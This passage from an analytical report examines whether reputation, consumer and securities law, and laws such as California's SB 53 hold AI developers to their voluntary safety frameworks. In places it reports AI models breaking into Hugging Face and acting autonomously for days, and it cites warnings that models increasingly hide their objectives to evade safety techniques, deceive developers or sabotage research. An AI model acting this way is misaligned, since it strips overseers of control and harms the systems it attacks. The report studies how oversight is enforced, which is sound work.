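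King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by using the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Their data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies; 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

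Members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members, and had started out dirtier than similar companies. When the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that the programme made members worse, but are more confident that it did not make them improve faster than other companies. Their models also explained only a small part of the variation in how fast companies improved.

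The industry as a whole began improving faster after 1990, but the members did not, possibly because the programme drew attention to the companies outside it. King and Lenox call this kind of protection a "smoke screen", because a shared code makes careful and careless companies look alike. A joint safety pledge by AI developers could do the same.

The association's president had invited the public to "track us", so in 1998 campaigners telephoned 187 of the members' factories with seven basic questions. At 72 of them, callers could not reach anyone who would answer, according to PIRG's *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998). By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, its representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He was replying to the research, but his reply does not show that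 the research caused the change.

### Factory safety in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. In response, more than 200 clothing brands, most of them European, eventually signed an Accord with trade unions that let the unions take a brand to binding arbitration. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies formed a separate Alliance, which gave unions no such right.

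In 2016 two international union federations used the Accord's arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands that had signed it, alleging that the brands had let suppliers miss repair deadlines and had not helped them pay for the work. Both brands settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories. The brands' names stayed confidential, so shoppers never learned which ones to avoid and played no part in the settlements.

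The settlements do not show that the Accord made factories safer than the Alliance did. In 2018 each programme reported that its factories had completed about 90% of the required repairs. Both programmes could pressure suppliers by stopping members from buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The Accord's arbitration also put pressure on the brands, which matters more for a company's own safety commitment.

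### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each for every company, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

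The average company scored 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple had the lowest, at 13%. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Support research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
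| Have insiders and outsiders test models for dangers | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two figures for model weights because it scores Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. The top score, for labelling audio and images, overstates how well companies did because many earned full marks without making any audio or images. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

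The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the earlier signers' businesses already fitted the commitments better. The study cannot show how much any company changed because it signed.

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a low score does not prove a breach. A company might protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, perhaps for security reasons. But a customer who wanted to punish poor security could not have told whether a silent company was protecting its weights. The companies disclosed more about what helps them sell. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations.

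The two researchers who scored the companies on their safety commitments initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 answers, partly because the commitments were ambiguous. Salesforce claimed credit for rewarding people who report security flaws, but it got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. If two researchers with a detailed scoring guide disagree this often, customers are unlikely to agree on which companies have broken their promises.

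### Anthropic's customers and investors

Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) more than tripled in about three months around the time it dropped its pause pledge. The company reported $14 billion on 12 February 2026, dropped the pledge on 24 February, and reported over $47 billion in May. If any customers bought less because of the change, the effect was too small to prevent that growth.

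The change may still have cost Anthropic sales. If it drove away customers worth 5% of sales, revenue would have reached about $49.5 billion without it. The two published figures can't reveal a loss of that size, because demand could have risen for many other reasons, such as better products, and easily hidden it. Measuring the loss would require a comparison, for example between customers who knew about the pledge and similar customers who did not.

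Customers who objected also needed a better supplier to switch to. OpenAI, an obvious alternative, had a competitor clause in its own framework. A customer who stayed with Anthropic may therefore have disliked the change but thought the other options were no safer.

Investors' reactions are even harder to observe. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in February 2026, so the news could not move a share price. A share price would have been a poor guide because investors may gain when a company gives itself more freedom to release products. Investors can also sue over misleading statements, but that is a legal penalty rather than a loss of reputation.

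### Employees and scorecards

Employees have sometimes forced companies to make commitments. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, and its staff did not have enough influence to prevent this.

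In 2026, employees of AI developers again pressed for more caution through resignations and an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, which made his warning more credible because leaving cost him money.

Within days, Amodei made his promise about outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Pressure from employees may have contributed, and so may that year's break-ins by both companies' models, but it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which mattered more.

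Scorecards have a clearer effect on what companies disclose than on what they do. AI developers scored an average of 37 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. The average rose to 58 by May 2024, after developers supplied information they had not published before. It fell to 40 in 2025, though the index had changed its criteria and some of the companies it covered. Companies apparently publish more when someone scores them, but the improvement may not last, and a company can raise its score without making any model safer.

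Wang and colleagues also point to an older index that scores technology companies on how well they respect their users' rights. An analysis of its 2018 edition, based on internal documents and interviews, found that it had given campaigners clear and newsworthy information. A scorecard may therefore influence companies mainly through people who already want to pressure them.

### When reputation works

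People can punish a company for breaking a commitment only if they know about the breach. The chemical industry's polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, but that those living within a few miles of a plant did. These neighbours knew which company to blame but could not easily move away. Distant customers could switch suppliers more easily than neighbours could move, but they had less reason to notice what happened at any one plant.

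The public also has to agree on what the company promised. OpenAI could answer its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its wording ambiguous, and a customer with no time to study the framework might reasonably have looked no further. A promise with a number and a date is much harder to call ambiguous, and it is also harder for a company to claim that new information has changed what the promise means.

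Even a clear and visible breach does the company little harm if the people who object have no practical way to leave. A business that depends on one developer's model may have to rewrite its software to switch to another. Most of the public cannot avoid the risk by refusing to use a model, because a dangerous one could harm people who have never used it.

Skilled engineers are probably the audience AI developers have most reason to fear. They can see test results that customers never see, they know what the company meant by its policy, and rival companies want to hire them. But a confidentiality agreement can stop them from telling outsiders what they know, and unvested shares can make leaving expensive. A company that wants reputational pressure to enforce its safety commitment should let its staff say publicly whether it has passed the promised test, and let anyone who resigns over a breach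 keep their shares.

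## Consumer and securities law on hedged statements

Few customers compare a company's safety claims with its conduct, but consumer agencies and shareholders' lawyers do so as part of their work. They rely on general laws against misleading statements, which apply to AI developers as they do to companies in other industries. A company that promises little of substance usually faces little risk under these laws because it has said little that could mislead people.

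### Deceiving consumers

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

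The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. "The world's most thoughtful AI" is puffery, while "tested by outside experts before release" is a factual claim the FTC can check. A hedged verb, as in "we aim to have experts test our models", would make the FTC's case harder.

A qualification protects a company only if readers are likely to notice it. The FTC warned in 1983 that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. A developer that advertised a pause pledge and put the escape clause in a footnote would be taking a risk.

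Privacy policies show how the FTC can enforce a promise that no law required. In the 1990s most American websites had no legal duty to publish a privacy policy, but many published one anyway. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, a web-hosting company, of misleading users about what it did with their personal information, and GeoCities settled. Two years later the online shop Toysmart went bankrupt and tried to sell its customers' details, which it had said it would never share. The FTC sued. It was willing to allow a sale to a similar business that would honour the policy, but a Disney subsidiary instead paid $50,000 for Toysmart to destroy the customer list.

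The FTC has also limited companies' power to amend their policies. Gateway Learning, which sold a reading course, promised not to rent out customers' information without their consent. It rented the information anyway and then rewrote its policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC charged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

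Habryka's comparison of Anthropic to a website that rewrites its privacy policy is therefore close to the Gateway case. But Gateway's customers had already given the company their personal information, and the new policy let it use that information in a new way. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge affected future models, and its customers could stop paying, so a similar case against it would be hard to build.

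The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order.

Frontier safety frameworks fit this law less well than privacy policies do. The frameworks mostly protect people who aren't the developer's customers, so a developer could argue that nobody chose its chatbot because of a rule about biological weapons. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, which would make that argument harder for Anthropic than for most developers.

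A developer could also call its framework a contribution to public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument after Marc Kasky sued it over its statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court held in 2002 that the statements could count as commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own business to potential customers. The US Supreme Court declined to settle the question, and Nike paid $1.5 million to end the case.

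### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which both companies had used to analyse safety incidents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, as Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026).

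The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Infobae reported that by 4 November the FTC had not announced any formal action against either company or a date for the testimony.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the FTC's investigation as concerning potentially unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC has not announced that it is examining safety claims in particular, but they appear to be in scope. An investigator with a company's marketing materials and internal records on safeguards can compare what the company told customers with what it did.

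Under the separate test for unfairness, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC could bring an unfairness case over AI models that broke into websites, and it would not have to point to any promise, so the company's careful wording would be no defence.

In a more direct test of safety claims, eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about how safe ChatGPT is. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, so it is much closer to ordinary consumer law than a dispute over a promise to prevent catastrophes would be.

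### What investors may rely on

American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts, meaning facts a reasonable investor would think important. Investors who sue over company statements made outside a share offering must also show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it.

Generic statements rarely support a securities fraud claim. The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements", and praised integrity in its code of ethics. In January 2016 the US government barred it from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans because of widespread failures, and its share price fell. In *Singh v Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the investors' case. The court called the code of ethics "a textbook example of puffery" and held that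 no reasonable investor would have relied on the other statements as assurances that Cigna was complying.

The same court had let a case proceed in 2014 against JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker. JinkoSolar's prospectus described its pollution equipment and round-the-clock monitoring teams but did not mention that the equipment was failing to prevent serious pollution. The court held that such a detailed description could mislead investors about how well the company was controlling its waste.

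Investors in the coal company Massey Energy also got past this stage. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had published accident rates that it said were better than the industry's. The investors alleged that the rates were false and that the company routinely put production ahead of safety. In 2012 a federal judge rejected Massey's argument that its safety statements were puffery. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, later settled for $265 million, so no trial established whether the statements were fraudulent.

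Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, faced criminal charges as well. Prosecutors accused him of misleading investors after the explosion with a statement that included "we strive to be in compliance with all regulations at all times". To show that this sentence was false, they had to convince the jury that the company was not even trying to comply. In 2015 the jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards but acquitted him of the charges about the statement. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not prove that the word "strive" led to the acquittal.

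A precise safety statement, such as a test score and a date, creates liability only if it misleads someone. An AI developer that meets its published target, or promptly reports that it will not, therefore faces much less legal risk. A lawyer who reads these cases might still recommend publishing "we take safety seriously" instead, which makes sense for a company that expects to miss its target.

### Opinions and forecasts

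Companies can also protect themselves by stating an opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in its share offering documents that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it for taking kickbacks from drug makers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

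The Supreme Court also held that an opinion can mislead by leaving out how the speaker reached it. If a company writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, an investor who assumed it had may have a claim. An AI developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" similarly implies that it has looked into the matter. If its own testers had reported the opposite, "we believe" would not necessarily protect it. However, the Court added that omitting a fact that points the other way does not always make an opinion misleading.

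A 1995 law created a "safe harbour" against private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, including management's plans. A company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could cause results to differ. It is also protected if the investors cannot prove that it actually knew the statement was false. Warnings that would suit any company may not count as meaningful, so the law gives companies a reason to write specific warnings but does not require them to make specific promises.

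The safe harbour does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Courts may still find that specific warnings in the prospectus kept a forecast from being misleading. But under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors in an offering can sue the company over a misleading registration statement without proving that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless. A company therefore has to word its statements about safety most carefully when it goes public.

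### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its S-1 prospectus on 26 October 2026. Boston 25 News counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which went public in June. Each warning also protects the company from lawsuits, so the length is not a good measure of candour. But that protection does give Anthropic a reason to tell investors about dangers it might prefer not to stress to customers.

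Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warned that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well they are aligned. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

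According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic committed to keep testing its models before release but would not guarantee that its safety measures would work or that other companies would adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. This position matches Amodei's September essay and leaves the company about as free as its Responsible Scaling Policy does.

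Amodei sounded much firmer on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. In a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised "unequivocally" that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment. The table shows his words beside those in the prospectus.

| Subject | To investors, in October | To the public, on 19 November |
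|---|---|---|
| Whether safeguards will keep up | AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" |
| Whether Anthropic can tell if a model is safe | Its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" | It will have confidence that its systems "will remain under human control" |
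| Whether it will slow down alone | Only as part of an industry-wide effort, on Mowshowitz's reading | "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" |

The first two rows are compatible, because in the prospectus Anthropic describes what might go wrong, and Amodei says what the company would then do. But together they imply long delays, because a company that is losing its ability to measure alignment will need more time to become confident. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

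The third row is harder to reconcile. Amodei attached no condition about rivals, so a reader could take him to mean that Anthropic would slow down alone. If he did, the company should add that commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which still commits Anthropic to much less. If he did not, he should have repeated the condition from his September essay.

His promise is more specific than Cigna's code of ethics because it names two activities that Anthropic controls, training and deployment. Its weak point is the word "confidence", which describes Anthropic's own state of mind. An investor would probably have to use the reasoning in *Omnicare* and show that the company either was not confident or had no proper basis for its confidence. Lawyers could also argue over whether a message on the first day of trading was part of the IPO and so outside the safe harbour.

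### What safety could cost the shareholders

AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that Anthropic set the price on 18 November. The shares opened the next day at $111.50. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Amodei said the money strengthened the company's resolve, and the figures partly support him. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Anthropic then received about $79.4 billion from the IPO and $26 billion from a private sale of shares, for a total of about $237 billion. Its contracts require it to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure, so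 it could probably afford to release nothing new for a year. But it has promised suppliers about $895 billion in all. A pause of several years would be very hard to finance unless older models kept selling or the suppliers agreed to wait.

Anthropic's shareholders could not vote to change course if they thought safety was costing them too much or the company was spending too little on it, because the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Those who wanted more spending on safety might be able to sue, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, holders of $2 million worth of listed shares (about 24,000 shares at the offer price) can bring such a case. They would probably lose, since the courts accept almost any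 informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve.

A claim under Section 11 would be a larger threat. If a misleading statement about safety came to light and the shares fell to $60, investors who bought at the $83 offer price could claim up to $23 a share. Across the 980 million shares in the offering, that is about $22.5 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. Someone who paid $111.50 and sold at $90 would recover nothing, because the law measures these losses from the offer price.

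Many buyers would also struggle to prove that their shares qualify under Section 11. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case about Slack, that investors can sue under Section 11 only over shares issued under the misleading registration statement. In most IPOs existing holders cannot sell for months, so early buyers know their shares came from the offering. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so anyone who bought on the exchange may have bought an employee's share instead.

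Even a successful securities claim would compensate only investors for a fall in the share price, not people injured by a model. It could still make it more expensive for a company to abandon a safety commitment, but only if the commitment was precise enough for a court to call it false.

### A law against vague promises

The European Union's Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, treats some vague environmental promises to consumers as misleading in themselves. A company may advertise its future environmental performance, for example with "climate neutral by 2040", only if it has made clear, objective and verifiable public commitments and has a detailed, realistic plan with measurable targets, dates and resources. An independent expert must check progress regularly and publish the findings. The directive also bans general labels such as "eco-friendly" unless the company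 can demonstrate excellent environmental performance.

A Dutch court had already reached a similar result under older consumer law. In March 2024 the Amsterdam District Court examined 19 environmental statements by the airline KLM and found 15 of them misleading. Some were too vague about the benefit they claimed. Others overstated the benefit of measures such as tree planting and alternative fuels, which reduce the harm from flying only slightly. The court told KLM to be honest and concrete in future, but did not order it to publish a correction because KLM no longer used the advertisements.

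The American court in Cigna's case thought vague words were harmless because no reasonable investor would rely on them, while the Dutch court in KLM's case thought they could give consumers a false impression. Investors may well be more sceptical than airline passengers. But in the experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues, followers trusted vague messages about as much as precise ones, which suggests the Dutch court was closer to the truth about ordinary readers.

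The directive does not apply to promises about AI safety, but a similar rule could. Google DeepMind's "we aim to share information" would fail because it has no target or date. Anthropic's goal of matching outsiders at finding jailbreaks would nearly pass, because it had a measure and a deadline and lacked only an independent check. The rule would work best for steps a company knows how to take, such as paying for outside tests or reaching a stated level of security.

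The rule would work less well for the dangers that matter most. Companies can measure carbon emissions in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for the risk that a model escapes human control, so a developer might promise only what is easy to count. A developer also could not write a realistic plan for solving a research problem that nobody yet understands, so the rule might stop it from telling consumers that it was trying to solve the problem.

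A company can always comply with such a rule by saying nothing. Some businesses have reportedly stopped publicising their environmental goals for fear of being accused of greenwashing, and AI developers could stop publicising their safety goals for the same reason. The public would lose little if vague reassurances disappeared, but it might also lose early warnings and honest statements of uncertainty.

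Lawmakers could avoid most of this by applying the rule only to claims companies use to sell products, and by exempting research papers and warnings about risk. They could also let a company advertise an uncertain goal if, beside the claim, the company admits that it does not know how to reach the goal and gives a date for reporting progress. Developers could still easily avoid the rule by saying nothing, unless another law required them to publish their safety plans.

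## Laws that oblige developers to follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Each developer writes most of its own rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them. Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

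### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must have a framework. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

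The framework must deal with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Harm from information that a model provides does not count if the public can get much the same information from a source other than another AI model of this general kind.

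The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but it mostly asks the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one.

| Subject | What SB 53 fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | The size and type of harm that counts as catastrophic | Which capabilities cross a threshold, and how to test for them |
| Safeguards | The framework must describe them | Which ones to use and how strong they must be |
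| Outside assessors | The framework must cover their use, and each release report must state how far they were involved | Who they are and what they may see |
| Updated models | A report is due by the release date of a new or "substantially modified" model | When a modification is substantial |
| Review | At least once a year | Whether to change anything |

After publishing a framework, the developer must "implement" and "comply with" it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not require advance notice or forbid weakening the framework, so a developer can apparently change a rule, release a model under the new rule and tell the public almost a month later.

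SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly misunderstands its own framework may therefore have a defence for claiming that it complied, but the exemption does not excuse the failure to comply.

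Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The section does not specify whether a month-long breach counts as one violation or thirty. At the revenue rate Anthropic reported in May 2026, the company takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes.

The Attorney General cannot observe what happens inside a developer, so he relies partly on its staff to report violations. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious incidents if they report a suspected violation to him, a federal authority or a senior colleague. It does not give them the same protection if they tell a journalist. The employee needs "reasonable cause" to believe that the company broke the law, which is much easier to have if the company wrote "we will not deploy until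 this test passes" in its framework than if it wrote "we consider further safeguards where appropriate".

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Developers still choose most of their framework's wording. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits. An earlier version of California's bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but its authors removed the requirement to reduce opposition.

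The European Union specifies more of what a framework must contain. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and they can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, state which levels they accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on this chapter, with separate sections on identifying, analysing and accepting risks.

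A framework that doesn't define what counts as too dangerous would fail the European code but might satisfy SB 53. Signatories to the code still set their own limits, though, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

The American laws may not last. A federal law could override SB 53, and Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

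### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Gallagher writes for, soon alleged that the release broke the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The dispute concerned the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires for large-scale internal use of a model with "High" cybersecurity capability. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring them based on the High rating alone, and said OpenAI did not appear to have them.

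OpenAI answered in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording "is ambiguous, and could give the impression" that any model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this explicit in future versions of the framework.

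OpenAI's reading is reasonable on safety grounds, because a model that is good at hacking but loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to escape or sabotage a research programme. But the critics were asking what the published text required. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it "doesn't look ambiguous to me" and that OpenAI could have changed its plan before the release.

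OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not establish because it had no robust test for it. It told Nolan that substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts showed no such ability. The system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

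OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that capability out, but for autonomy it accepted imperfect tests as enough to rule the capability out. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, the safeguards would probably have been due under its own reading of its framework too. OpenAI could not claim that it already had those safeguards. It had monitored internal use of its models for five months, but it reviewed that use only after it happened, and it admitted that this would not be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal use.

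OpenAI would have broken SB 53 only if the Preparedness Framework was the document the statute obliged it to follow and a court preferred the Midas Project's reading. Even then, OpenAI's good faith might protect it from liability for publicly claiming to be "confident in our compliance", but not for failing to add the safeguards. OpenAI could have avoided most of this risk by amending the framework the day before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

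### What California has done since

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office is not known to have acted over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models had apparently worked independently for days. That looks like the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had made a condition for applying its safeguards, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about its framework but said it was reviewing the incident.

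Critics also thought that the models had reached the framework's top level, "Critical", which would have obliged OpenAI to halt development. But Johnston pointed out that one criterion for that level requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI could argue that the flaws used against Hugging Face were not severe enough. A model can also reach the level through a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, and that criterion does not include the phrase.

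By the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. On its title page, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants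 a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

The older laws have advantages over SB 53 for the state. SB 53's only penalties are small fines. A nuisance claim also doesn't depend on what OpenAI wrote in its framework, so ambiguous wording is no defence. And the Hugging Face attack might not count as a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 requires developers to report. The definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, though it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls.

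### Why a developer might write less

Suppose a developer's lawyers are choosing between two sentences on internal use: "We will not use a High model internally until our monitoring can block a harmful action before it happens" and "We consider whether additional monitoring is appropriate." SB 53 requires only that the developer describe its approach to the risks of internal use, and both sentences do that. The first would be much easier to break. Before 2026 it would have brought the developer some goodwill at little legal risk, but now the developer could be fined for breaking it.

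A $1 million fine is too small to explain much caution by itself. If a firm promise had a 10% chance of leading to one violation, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. The developer probably has more to fear from an investigation, bad publicity, or a larger lawsuit that quotes the promise. A larger fine would discourage developers from breaking promises, but also from making them. If a state raised the fine to $100 million and let companies decide what to put in their frameworks, the frameworks might get much shorter.

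SB 53 gives developers some reason not to delete rules from their frameworks. A developer that deletes a rule must publish the new text and its reasons for the change, so journalists and rivals can see what was removed. Vague wording in the first version attracts less attention because nothing has been deleted.

### Vaguer or firmer since January 2026?

Anthropic provides the clearest evidence of this incentive. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it named its Responsible Scaling Policy as the kind of practice the law would formalise, and said companies would be publicly accountable for their frameworks. On 19 December it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic used a separate document for this, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and wrote that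 the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

Gallagher considers the compliance document much thinner because it sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's pause pledge was in the other document, so the company could drop it in February 2026 without changing the text it had designated for SB 53. In its December announcement, Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that developers could not abandon commitments "quietly". Anthropic dropped the pledge openly, but the legal duty to comply with a framework did not protect it.

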